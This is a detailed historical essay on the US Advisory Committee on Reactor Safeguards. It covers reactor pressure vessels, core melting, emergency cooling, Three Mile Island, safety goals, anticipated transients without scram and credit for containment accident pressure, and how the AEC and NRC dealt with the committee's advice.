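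Even so, the committee asked for better stress analysis and better inspection of vessels, in the factory and in service. It also wanted designers to plan for a vessel that burst anyway. The containment should withstand the pressure and the flying debris, and the emergency cooling should still work if the vessel moved or broke. If the designers couldn't rule out a breach, they should find some other way to prevent a large release. The committee thought such measures would become "desirable, even prudent" as companies built more and larger reactors closer to cities.

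The AEC released the letter with its own statement attached, which it had never done before. In the statement, the AEC promised faster research and said it would keep judging each reactor case by case. The industry was openly hostile. One unnamed representative complained that companies always had to prove things, whereas the committee's members "can just think, opine". A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, a vessel manufacturer, said he believed the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero". Another critic asked whether the committee knew something that the industry did not. The question was reasonable, since the committee had not pointed to any defective vessel. The committee was concerned that everyone had designed their plants as if a vessel could not fail.

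The AEC acted on about half of the advice. Its regulatory staff told companies to design plants so that inspectors could examine the vessels for cracks. In August 1967 it also issued detailed criteria for making and testing vessels, which went beyond the engineers' code. The engineers' society found the criteria too prescriptive but eventually adopted several of them. *Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels* (Bender, 1982) dates a "concerted effort" on vessel safety from the committee's letter. Bender was a member of the committee, but the sequence of events supports his account.

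The staff largely ignored the request for designs that could cope with a burst vessel. Walker traces this to a disagreement about where to build reactors. The committee was open to eventually putting them in cities if they had extra safeguards. The staff opposed city sites for the foreseeable future and believed it would have to require any new safeguard at every plant, including remote ones.

In July 1968 the committee drafted another letter to Seaborg. It was pleased with the progress on making and inspecting vessels, but still thought reactors in much more populous places would need substantial additional measures. The committee never sent the letter, and Walker could not establish why. Okrent made the same point in comments he added to the committee's published report on the Zion reactors in Illinois.

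### The core-melting letter that the committee did not send

In the summer of 1966 the committee was reviewing two more reactors. Dresden 3 would be a copy of Dresden 2, and one member, Theos Thompson, predicted "a very easy time". Indian Point 2, on the Hudson River north of New York City, would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the reactor already on the site. In June, members asked what would happen if the core melted. General Electric, the builder of Dresden 3, had no satisfactory answer, and Westinghouse, the builder of Indian Point 2, did little better.

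Both companies improved their emergency cooling instead. General Electric had already planned spray and injection systems, and it added a system for flooding the core. Westinghouse offered two independent flooding systems and a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure that would catch and solidify any fuel that melted through the vessel. But Westinghouse did not regard the core catcher as a proven safeguard, and the committee later agreed that the plant could do without it. Both designs depended on preventing the core from melting.

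The members were divided again and chose the same compromise as in 1965. They supported both reactors in letters dated 16 August, one of them the ACRS's *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), and planned to write to Seaborg separately about core melting. According to Walker, Okrent drafted that letter with fellow members Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino. They called such an accident unlikely but urged the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to survive a melted core even if the cooling failed. They wanted this work to reach "a high state of development" within two years. They considered existing designs adequate for remote sites but not for populous areas.

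The AEC had complained that the 1965 letter took it by surprise, so this time the committee showed its draft to Harold Price, head of the regulatory staff. Price passed it to the commissioners. On 8 September they met the committee and asked it to withhold the letter, which they feared "might lead to misunderstanding by the public". Indian Point 2 had already met some opposition. Seaborg also worried about the effect on the industry. He proposed that the AEC set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling, and that the committee wait for its report.

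Several members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. The committee agreed to wait anyway, in effect giving up a public warning in exchange for an investigation that the AEC would organise. Members thought the task force was a good idea and hoped that the draft had already impressed the AEC. They also worried about their standing with an industry that had been calling them capricious.

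The delay came at a convenient time for the AEC, which held the public hearing on Indian Point 2 on 14 and 15 September, less than a week after the meeting, and issued the construction permit on 14 October, according to a later AEC letter. Elizabeth Hogan, a critic of nuclear power, later quoted the committee's published advice on the plant's emergency cooling in a complaint that the Joint Committee forwarded to Seaborg, but she could not quote the draft on core melting because the public had never seen it.

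The committee did put part of its case on the record in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), which Okrent signed on 12 October. It listed molten fuel first, and asked for prompt research on steam explosions and hydrogen. It also asked industry to study designs that could handle a broken cooling system followed by a failure of the emergency cooling. A specialist could probably have inferred the members' fears from this. But the letter does not mention containment, or the members' view that existing designs were inadequate for populous areas. The NRC's *ACRS 1966 Letter Reports* index lists this letter and the two reactor reports, but does not indicate that another draft existed.

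The commissioners had decent reasons not to rush design changes. The committee itself thought the accident very unlikely, and the staff had no intention of approving sites closer to cities than Indian Point. These reasons do much less to justify keeping the advisers' opinion from people who were about to attend a hearing on the plant.

None of this broke the publication law, which covered the reports on the two applications but not a letter about reactors in general. The committee supported each reactor in those reports and planned to raise its broader worry in a separate letter, which it could then agree to drop. A duty to publish covers only what advisers choose to write down and send. The committee also deliberated in private at the time. It now edits its letters in public, which would make it harder to drop one unnoticed.

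### What the task force concluded

Price appointed William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former member of the committee, to lead the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. The AEC wanted a report in about two months, but the task force took a year. In December 1966 Ergen warned the committee that the group's composition might make the report too optimistic. Walker reports that Ergen and a minority of his colleagues considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to some revisions. The AEC then asked for more changes, including greater emphasis on how unlikely severe accidents were.

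Even so, the report confirmed the committee's central fear. The task force concluded that if the emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. The fuel might get through it in a few hours to a few days. Walker describes the report, published in October 1967, as the first official public statement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. Okrent and his colleagues had finished their draft on the subject 14 months earlier. The AEC's press release left out the finding, and the agency withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to obtain.

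The task force was much less helpful on design. It thought existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a meltdown, and it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" to design reactors that could survive one. In February 1968 the committee told Seaborg it was disappointed to find so little about new designs. The AEC's staff was also uneasy. Public safety now depended largely on emergency cooling, because the containment was in doubt, and the staff did not think existing tests were good enough to show that the cooling would work.

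### Emergency cooling on trial

The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for "loss-of-fluid tests", which it had hoped to have ready by 1965. By early 1970 it did not expect to run the main experiments until late 1974. Weak management by the contractor and a 1967 redesign that shifted the tests from melting a core to cooling one caused some of the delay. Money was also short because the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. It spent about $23 million a year on the safety of water-cooled reactors between 1968 and 1971, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. The committee had been urging faster and better research since the early 1960s. Walker concludes that the commissioners let the programme drift.

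In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small-scale tests. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one coolant loop where commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The tests therefore didn't prove that a real system would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict how real systems would perform.

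Experiments at Oak Ridge raised a separate problem with the cladding around the fuel, which can swell when it overheats and narrow the channels for cooling water. Industry tests had put the swelling at no more than 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it might exceed 100 percent. Hot cladding can also become brittle and shatter, and the core may then collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through. Manufacturers believed that cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. At Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950.

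The AEC handled the news much as it had handled the Fermi letter. Price asked a group under Stephen Hanauer, another former chairman of the committee, to study the problem, and wanted no public discussion until the group reported. The AEC did not even inform the Joint Committee until two of its members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971. For years the government's budget office had asked why the AEC needed safety research if it was already licensing reactors, and critics now questioned the licensing because the research was unfinished.

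On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Companies had to show that after a loss of coolant their cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. They also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still rushing out would be lost. A few plants would have to run at slightly lower power to comply. The committee broadly approved but asked the AEC to make clear that the criteria were only interim.

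The dispute over emergency cooling continued despite the criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licences. Walker considers its language alarmist, but researchers at Oak Ridge privately shared some of its doubts and questioned whether 2,300 degrees was low enough. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant an operating licence. Five years earlier, the AEC had asked the committee to hold back its letter, partly to avoid trouble over the same reactor.

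The AEC responded with a single set of hearings that would apply to every plant. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, the hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule of 1973 made small but important changes to the interim criteria, including lowering the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, and required companies to use deliberately pessimistic calculations. LOFT ran its first nuclear test of a large pipe break in December 1978, and the results indicated that the required calculations erred on the side of caution.

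The rule was meant to keep a core from melting. It did not address the unsent letter's request for reactors that could withstand a melted core if the emergency cooling failed. Okrent had not changed his mind by the time he published his history. Jordan quotes him as saying it would "probably be necessary" to add design features to limit the consequences of such an accident.

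## The committee before and after Three Mile Island

The argument over emergency cooling had mostly been about large pipe breaks. Less than four months after the LOFT test, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted because coolant leaked through a single valve. By then the committee advised the NRC, which had taken over from the AEC in 1975, but the committee's legal duties had not changed. It had formally asked for more work on unlikely accidents at the reactor that melted. One of its members had also asked, less formally and about a different plant, whether operators might misread the same type of gauge that operators misread at Three Mile Island.

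### The stuck valve

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's coolant, so without that water the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release some of the coolant, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the valve appeared to have closed.

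Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that is connected to the coolant pipes and normally contains a pocket of steam to cushion changes in pressure. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency water.

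President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. According to its report, published that October, the operators went more than two hours without recognising that they were losing coolant, and did not think the procedure for such an accident applied. They eventually stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve. But much of the core was already badly damaged, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

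The NRC had given neither valve much scrutiny, as it concentrated on equipment that it classed as "safety-related". It left the relief valve out of that class because the block valve behind it could stop a leak, and it left out the block valve because the relief valve was in front of it.

### The 1976 recommendation

The committee reviewed Three Mile Island's operating licence in 1976. Kemeny's inquiry found that the committee had recommended further evaluations of possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. It had made the same recommendation about at least one other plant. The NRC staff designated the matter a "generic issue", meaning one that affected a number of plants, which allowed the NRC to license any of them without resolving it. Three Mile Island received its licence in 1978 with the issue still open.

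It can be reasonable to treat a problem as generic. If twenty plants share a weakness, it makes little sense to delay whichever one is next in line, and one general solution may be better than twenty improvised ones. The committee had reasoned similarly in the 1960s, when it supported Dresden 2 and Indian Point 2 and addressed its broader fears about pressure vessels and core melting separately. But its 1976 advice had a deadline, the start of commercial operation at a particular plant, and the generic label removed it. According to Kemeny's inquiry, the NRC had a history of leaving generic problems unresolved for many years.

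The inquiry also shared Justice Douglas's objection to two-step licensing. By the operating-license stage, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

It is harder to say whether the evaluations would have prevented the accident. The recommendation, as the inquiry reported it, did not mention a stuck valve or a misleading gauge. The best argument that it might have helped is that a study of less likely accidents would have had to go beyond the NRC's requirement. The NRC required applicants to analyse only accidents that began with a single failure, not those in which two components failed independently, and several things went wrong at Three Mile Island. But the analysts would still have had to pick a small leak from the pressurizer out of many possibilities, and then consider how the operators would interpret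 it.

Better instruments might have helped even if nobody had predicted the accident. The NRC had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, opposed this, partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, which were more severe than those the NRC required designers to plan for. The requirement was still delayed in 1979. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures measured in the core, which added to the confusion when the operators tried to lower the pressure quickly.

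The industry's objection resembles the one the committee faced in the 1960s, when it asked for designs that could cope with a burst vessel or a melted core. However, the inquiry's finding on instruments concerns a proposal within the NRC that the inquiry does not attribute to the committee. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that the agency neglected the committee's advice than the 1976 recommendation is.

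### The question about water level

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, was also a part-time consultant to the committee. In 1977 he analysed very small leaks in a reactor made by Babcock and Wilcox, the company that also supplied the Three Mile Island reactor. He realised that the pressurizer could look full while the rest of the system was short of water, and that operators who trusted it might turn off the emergency cooling too soon.

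Michelson gave a draft to Jesse Ebersole, a committee member who had also worked at TVA. That autumn Ebersole raised the subject in questions about Pebble Springs, a proposed plant in Oregon. In January 1978 NRC staff wrote an internal memorandum about the same danger. TVA sent Michelson's analysis to Babcock and Wilcox a few months later. Before the accident, neither the NRC nor the manufacturer passed the warning on to the utilities running such reactors. Kemeny's inquiry reported that people at various levels of the NRC had raised the problem, but that it "fell between the cracks".

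This warning matched the accident much more closely than the 1976 recommendation did, but it had less formal standing. Michelson was a consultant who had written his analysis as a TVA engineer, and Ebersole was one committee member asking questions about a plant that had not been built. The committee does not appear to have written a letter on the subject before the accident, so the staff had no committee recommendation to accept or refuse. The publication law did not cover Michelson's draft. Ebersole's questions did, however, reach people who could have acted on the problem.

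Operators had meanwhile made this mistake in a real incident. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock and Wilcox reactor, interrupted the emergency injection of water during a loss of coolant. The NRC left the interruption out of its published description and filed the incident under "valve malfunction". In 1978 one of the agency's inspectors tried to draw attention to what the operators had done. After about five months without result, he went directly to two commissioners, who met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island and thought the matter serious enough to explore further.

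If the committee had put Michelson's point in a letter to the Commission, the agency would have been less likely to lose track of it, and utilities and their engineers could have read it too. That might have been enough, because the remedy was fairly simple. Operators needed to know that a high reading in the pressurizer did not prove that the core was covered. But the staff had received the 1976 recommendation in a formal review and had simply reclassified it. They could have done the same with a letter about small leaks, since the problem affected a whole family of reactors.

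### What Kemeny's inquiry proposed

Kemeny's inquiry called the committee the only body independent of the NRC staff that regularly reviewed safety questions, but found weaknesses in how it worked. The members were part-time, generally met once a month for a limited period and had very few staff of their own, so they relied heavily on the NRC's staff, whose work they criticised, to follow up their concerns. The committee had no firm guidelines or procedures, and its members tended to concentrate on their own specialities, which made the reviews fragmented.

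The compulsory reviews added to the committee's workload. *Commission Recommendations*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, proposed changes that would have let the committee choose which licence applications to review. An agency still could not have withheld an application from the committee to avoid awkward questions about a reactor, which the AEC could do before 1957.

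The inquiry wanted the members to stay part-time because it thought full-time federal employment might compromise their independence and quality. It asked instead for more staff who could do independent analysis, and for particular attention to public health, where it thought the committee needed to improve.

It also proposed to give the committee considerably more power in the cases it did take up:

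- The committee could join a licensing hearing as a party, raise any safety issue and argue for its views.
- It could require the agency to respond formally to any submission it made.
- It would have similar rights when the agency was writing regulations, and could itself start a rulemaking on a safety problem common to many plants.

The second of these would have created a general duty for the agency to respond when the committee wanted an answer, though not to agree. It would have been useful in a case like the 1976 recommendation, but perhaps not decisive, because the staff had in a sense already answered by calling the matter generic. A formal response would at least have obliged the agency to defend that answer to the committee, which could then have contested it at a hearing. Kemeny's inquiry separately recommended that the agency explain each final regulation fully and respond to the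 main comments on it, including the committee's.

If the committee became a party to hearings, opposing lawyers would presumably treat it like any other party, and its members might spend their limited time preparing testimony. The inquiry tried to address part of this problem by letting individual members testify if they wished but protecting them from subpoenas. A member who appeared voluntarily or made an individual written submission in a proceeding would lose that protection for that proceeding.

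The inquiry thought more was needed than a stronger committee. It wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, and a second outside body of up to 15 people, appointed by the president, to oversee both the agency and the industry. This body would include at least one state governor and members of the general public, and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. The NRC's own special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also favoured a single administrator when it reported in January 1980.

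### The rule of April 1981

The committee discussed the proposals about its own future while it was dealing with the aftermath of the accident. The minutes of the NRC's *236th ACRS Meeting* list interim comments on the proposals alongside reports on the lessons of Three Mile Island, a pause in licensing and low-power operation of the Sequoyah reactor in Tennessee. On 15 January 1980 the committee's chairman, Milton Plesset, sent its views to the NRC's chairman, John Ahearne. According to the NRC's *Task V.C*, a record of how the agency dealt with this part of its plan, the committee agreed that its role should be stronger.

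The NRC's action plan of May 1980, revised that August, called for legislation to end the committee's compulsory reviews. It also called for the Commission to consider the committee's views on the rest of Kemeny's proposals. The legislation did not pass, other attempts before and since have also failed, and section 182b still requires the reviews. The committee did not gain the right to join hearings as a party either.

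In April 1981 the NRC amended its procedural regulations to give the committee a part in rulemaking on safety issues. The NRC's present duty to respond to the committee's rulemaking recommendations within 90 days comes from this amendment. Kemeny's inquiry had wanted the committee to have the stronger power to start rulemaking itself.

Because of this amendment, the NRC recorded the task of strengthening the committee as resolved. That seems generous, since the inquiry had asked for a formal response to any submission, including one about a particular reactor, and the amendment covered only proposed regulations. The amendment would not have applied to the committee's 1976 advice on Three Mile Island, which concerned what should happen before one plant started commercial operation. It might have helped once the staff had called the issue generic, because the committee could then have recommended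 a regulation for all the affected plants and required an answer.

The NRC was also reluctant to add other outside bodies. President Carter created a temporary oversight committee in March 1980, but that July the Commission decided that it needed neither further advisory committees nor an independent board to investigate accidents. It did arrange to hear periodically from a wider range of outside groups. In 1984 Congress made the agency study an independent investigator again. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which wrote the resulting report, found the NRC's investigations competent but recommended a statutory office of nuclear safety whose director would report to the Commission. The agency adopted many of the smaller improvements in the report, and its chairman, Lando Zech, told Congress in July 1986 that no major deficiencies justified a separate board.

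### A number for acceptable risk

The committee had more success with its own proposal for quantitative safety goals, which state in figures how much risk from a reactor is acceptable. It wrote to the NRC in favour of them on 16 May 1979, seven weeks after the accident. Without a figure, the staff and the industry could argue indefinitely about whether an accident was too unlikely to plan for, as they had over burst vessels and melted cores.

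A goal of this kind is useful only if engineers can estimate the risk to compare with it. They usually do this through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each sequence might begin and how likely each further failure is, and combine the results. The AEC had commissioned the first large assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in the early 1970s. Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) traces that decision partly to the committee's advice on core melting and to the report of Ergen's task force.

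One of the NRC's later figures shows what a goal means in practice. The agency adopted a supporting goal that serious core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation at a given reactor. Suppose that 100 reactors exactly meet it. Together they accumulate 100 years of operation every calendar year, so the chance of core damage somewhere among them is about 1 in 100 each year. Over 40 years they accumulate 4,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

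1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. That may sound alarming for a safety goal, but core damage is not the same as a large release of radioactive material. Three Mile Island suffered the first and largely avoided the second because its containment held. A goal for core damage therefore needs another for how well the containment performs, or the agency could meet the first and still leave the public at considerable risk.

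The committee acknowledged in its letter that measurements of risk were uncertain and that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, or even the only one. It argued that numerical goals would still give people a yardstick for that judgement. This seems right, although a risk assessment leaves out whatever the analysts fail to imagine. An analyst who assumed that operators would always read the pressurizer correctly would have calculated a reassuringly low risk for Three Mile Island.

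In 1980 the committee produced trial goals in a report called *An Approach to Quantitative Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*. This was unusual, since the committee normally reviewed proposals that the staff or a company had written. The NRC describes the 1980 goals as the first quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants and the basis of its later work.

The committee's goals probably came first. It is less certain how far they shaped the final policy, because the histories that give the committee the most credit come from people close to it. Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote the Nuclear News article, works in the committee's office, although he wrote it in a personal capacity. The office has since published his longer history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), as part of an effort to preserve the committee's institutional memory. A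 report on a workshop that the NRC held while it was developing the policy describes a smaller role for the committee. The workshop's main discussion paper was a separate document on preliminary policy considerations, and participants used the committee's report as one example of how the ideas might work in practice.

The Commission adopted its safety goal policy in 1986, seven years after the committee's letter. Under the policy, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar limit applies to deaths from cancer.

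The Commission later told the staff to aim for this level of risk when writing regulations, but not to use the safety goals to decide individual licensing cases. According to an NRC policy paper, the committee recommended in August 1996 that the Commission go further and use the goals to derive guidelines for action at particular plants.

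## Two long disputes, over failed shutdowns and emergency pumps

The committee hoped that a numerical safety goal would shorten arguments about unlikely accidents. When it proposed one in May 1979, it had already spent ten years on a dispute over reactors that fail to shut down. The NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1984. In a second dispute, over the pressure that emergency pumps need, the Commission considered the committee's advice but voted for the staff's position.

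### Control rods that stay out

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* defines a transient as a problem that causes uncontrolled changes in a reactor's power or makes it harder to remove heat from the core. A valve closing or a pump stopping can cause one. Engineers expect some transients to happen at least once in the life of a plant. The reactor should respond with a scram, the rapid insertion of its control rods. In an "anticipated transient without scram", one of these expected transients occurs and the rods fail to go in.

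In a boiling-water reactor, water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis*, a background paper by the NRC's staff, describes what is typically the worst case for this design. If the valves on the steam lines close, the pressure rises and collapses the steam bubbles in the core. Liquid water slows neutrons much better than steam does, so the chain reaction speeds up. The steam escapes through relief valves into a large pool of water inside the containment, where it condenses and heats the pool. Without the control rods, the operators have to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, before the pool gets too hot to condense the steam.

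Designers had given the shutdown system duplicate parts so that one could fail harmlessly. Early in 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, pointed out that a single cause might disable the duplicates together. (Nuclear News dates his warning to January, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* to February.)

Some invented numbers show why this mattered. Suppose that a reactor has five disturbances a year that call for a scram, and two switches, either of which can trigger it. Each switch fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both switches fail together once in 1,000,000 attempts, so the rate of failed shutdowns is

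5 per year × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000 years

For 100 such reactors, that is one failure every 2,000 years. Now suppose that one in 20 switch failures has a cause that disables both switches, such as poor maintenance. Both then fail about once in 20,000 attempts, and the rate becomes

5 per year × 1/20,000 = 1 in 4,000 years

or one every 40 years for 100 reactors. Each switch is as reliable as before, but the reactors fail to shut down 50 times as often. (Not every such failure would melt a core. That depends on the disturbance and on what the operators do next.)

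Operating experience could not show which of these rates was more accurate. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system works in all of n attempts, its failure probability could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate worse than 1 in 1,000,000 would therefore take about 3,000,000 successful scrams in a row, or 6,000 years at the 100 reactors' combined rate of 500 a year. Everyone had to rely instead on models of how the parts might fail, and people could disagree widely about those models.

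### Fifteen years from warning to rule

The committee took up Epler's point almost immediately. According to Nuclear News, the committee's reports on the Hatch 1 and Brunswick reactors recommended that the applicants study how to stop a common failure from defeating the scram, and how to make the consequences tolerable if it did. The AEC began its own studies of both questions.

The AEC's staff did not resist the advice. By April 1972 they had drafted requirements for companies seeking construction permits and asked for the committee's comments. The committee sent them on 10 May in a letter that the NRC has published. The staff published a technical position in September 1973. In October 1975 the committee agreed with a staff proposal to treat two classes of plant alike, according to another letter in the NRC collection.

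The main resistance came from industry. The NRC staff's 1978 report *Anticipated transients without scram for light water reactors* acknowledged that the 1973 position had been controversial from the start, and that the industry considered the staff's 1975 reviews of the manufacturers' analyses too conservative. An article in *Nuclear Safety*, *Anticipated transients without scram*, presented work by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It argued that the models were pessimistic because they predicted significantly more failures than had occurred. This was a fair criticism of the models, but a short record without failures is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several decades.

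By July 1979 Stephen Hanauer, the former committee chairman who had worked on emergency cooling for the AEC, was losing patience. In *Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, subtitled "Will It Ever End?", Hanauer (1979) wrote that a resolution had "seemed assured several times" but that the staff still had not reached one. In March 1980 the staff proposed a solution in the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1980). The proposal would phase in the changes, starting with improvements to equipment and procedures over the next one to two years. The committee sent its views to the NRC's chairman on 16 April, in a letter that the NRC has also published. The committee cited letters that the companies running Maine Yankee and Vermont Yankee had written the week before.

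On 28 June 1980, operators at the third Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama tried to scram it during a routine shutdown, but 76 of its 185 control rods did not go in fully. Water had collected in pipework that needed to be empty for the rods to move, so one fault affected many rods at once. The operators needed several attempts and about 15 minutes to insert them all. Strictly speaking, this was not a transient without scram, because no disturbance had preceded it and more than half the rods had worked.

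The failure at the Salem plant in New Jersey was much closer to Epler's warning. On 25 February 1983 the first reactor there received an automatic signal to shut down, but both of its trip breakers, the switches that release the control rods, failed to open. The operators shut it down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, when the operators had shut the reactor down so quickly that nobody noticed. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* lists the task force report and the bulletin on trip breakers that the NRC issued that year.

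Dircks (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, asked the Commission in July, less than five months after Salem, to approve a final rule. The NRC published it in June 1984. The rule required boiling-water reactors to have a second way to trigger the control rods, a boron injection system of a set capacity, and equipment that lowers the power by automatically stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core. Pressurised-water reactors, whose coolant stays liquid and makes steam in separate steam generators, had to have equipment independent of the normal shutdown system to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply to those generators.

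The committee, through its consultant Epler, deserves the credit for raising the problem. An NRC rulemaking notice says it became apparent only in 1969 that the danger might be greater than earlier analyses had indicated, and traces this to the committee's consultant. Neither failure started the process, since the staff had put forward detailed requirements three months before Browns Ferry and the NRC had formally proposed a rule in 1981. But the staff had been about to require changes since 1972, and the rule came only after two reactors had failed to shut down as designed. The failures probably explain why the NRC finished the rule when it did, although Three Mile Island had also made people less willing to dismiss unlikely accidents. A duty to respond to the committee would have done little to speed up the rule, because the staff had responded and mostly agreed.

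### Pressure at the pump inlet

The pool that condenses steam in a boiling-water reactor also supplies water for emergency cooling. After a pipe breaks, pumps send hot water from the pool to the core, and the water runs out of the break and back to the pool. Later in such an accident, pressurised-water reactors similarly recirculate water that collects at the bottom of the containment.

Hot water boils easily if its pressure drops. If the pressure inside a pump falls below the water's vapour pressure, the pressure at which it boils at that temperature, bubbles form and then collapse where the pressure is higher. This is called cavitation. The collapsing bubbles send out small shock waves that can erode the pump, and the pump delivers less water. Engineers measure the protection against cavitation as a height of water, the net positive suction head:

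H = (P − V) / (ρ × g) + z − f

P is the pressure in the containment, V is the vapour pressure of the water, ρ is its density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. z is the height of the water's surface above the pump, and f is the pressure lost to friction in the pipes and strainers, expressed as a height of water. Each pump needs a minimum value of H, which engineers find by testing the pump.

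Suppose that a pump needs 6 metres, its water surface is 4 metres above it, and friction costs 1 metre. The water is at 95 degrees Celsius (203 Fahrenheit), where its vapour pressure is about 85 kilopascals and each metre of water adds about 9.4 kilopascals. With the containment at normal atmospheric pressure, 101 kilopascals,

H = (101 − 85) / 9.4 + 4 − 1 ≈ 4.7 metres

which is not enough. But the steam from the broken pipe also raises the pressure in the containment. If it reaches 150 kilopascals,

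H = (150 − 85) / 9.4 + 4 − 1 ≈ 9.9 metres

and the pump works. It needs about 12 of the 49 extra kilopascals. Counting on them is what the NRC calls taking credit for containment accident pressure.

A reactor that runs at higher power leaves more decay heat, so the water gets hotter. At 100 degrees Celsius, the water's vapour pressure is about 101 kilopascals, and the same pump would need about 28 kilopascals of extra pressure. The dispute therefore came to centre on companies that wanted to increase the power of existing reactors.

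### The committee's objection

In the 1960s the committee worried that a melting core would break the containment. Pumps that depend on accident pressure create the opposite problem, because a leak in the containment could stop them and so melt the core. Radioactive material could then escape through the leak. The staff's background paper traces the concern to the committee's reviews of several boiling-water reactors in the late 1960s. The AEC responded in November 1970 with a guide that advised designers to assume no increase in containment pressure.

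The guide was not binding, and the AEC did not apply it to plants it had already licensed with the credit. More plants asked for the credit in the 1990s. In 1992 insulation blocked the pump strainers at the Barsebäck reactor in Sweden, and American companies found that debris could cause more friction in their strainers than they had assumed. Some could no longer show enough pressure at the pumps without counting the accident pressure. From 2003 the NRC's guidance allowed operating reactors to count it where the design "cannot be practicably altered". Borchardt (2011), in *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*, found that 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 position.

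The committee objected to the credit in June 1997, but that December it accepted the staff's practice and asked mainly for a broader look at possible accidents. William Shack, a committee member, nevertheless told the commissioners in the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2009) that he thought the committee had been consistent since the 1970s. He also said that most plants met the 1970 position, which is hard to reconcile with Borchardt's figures. He may not have been counting the many pressurised-water plants whose calculations set the containment pressure equal to the vapour pressure of the water. This makes the first term of the formula zero and ignores some of the pressure that would be there, but it still relies on an intact containment when the water is above its normal boiling point.

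The committee also supported individual power increases while it objected to the general practice. In January 2006 it wrote favourably about a large increase at Vermont Yankee, though it wanted the uncertainties treated more rigorously. In February 2007 it supported a 5 percent increase at Browns Ferry's first reactor but questioned the analysis of a fire there.

By March 2009 the committee wanted firmer conditions. Shack explained that some plants seeking larger increases would need virtually all the predicted accident pressure, and for a long time. To preserve that pressure, their operators might have to act against their usual response to an accident. At some plants the pumps would cavitate even with full credit. The committee wanted each company to show first that changing its equipment to avoid needing the credit was impractical. If such changes were impractical, the credit should be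 small and brief, or the company should show that the added risk was small.

The committee repeated this advice in May 2010, with an exemption for plants that needed the credit only under very pessimistic assumptions. Several members added comments opposing the exemption.

### A small risk or a 750-fold one

The staff had studied one type of boiling-water reactor and found that the credit added very little risk. In the NRC's *Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2010), Shack pointed out that the staff's work also showed the risk would be about 750 times higher than they had calculated if the accident pressure were always lost. He called this "probably a conservative estimate", but the best available.

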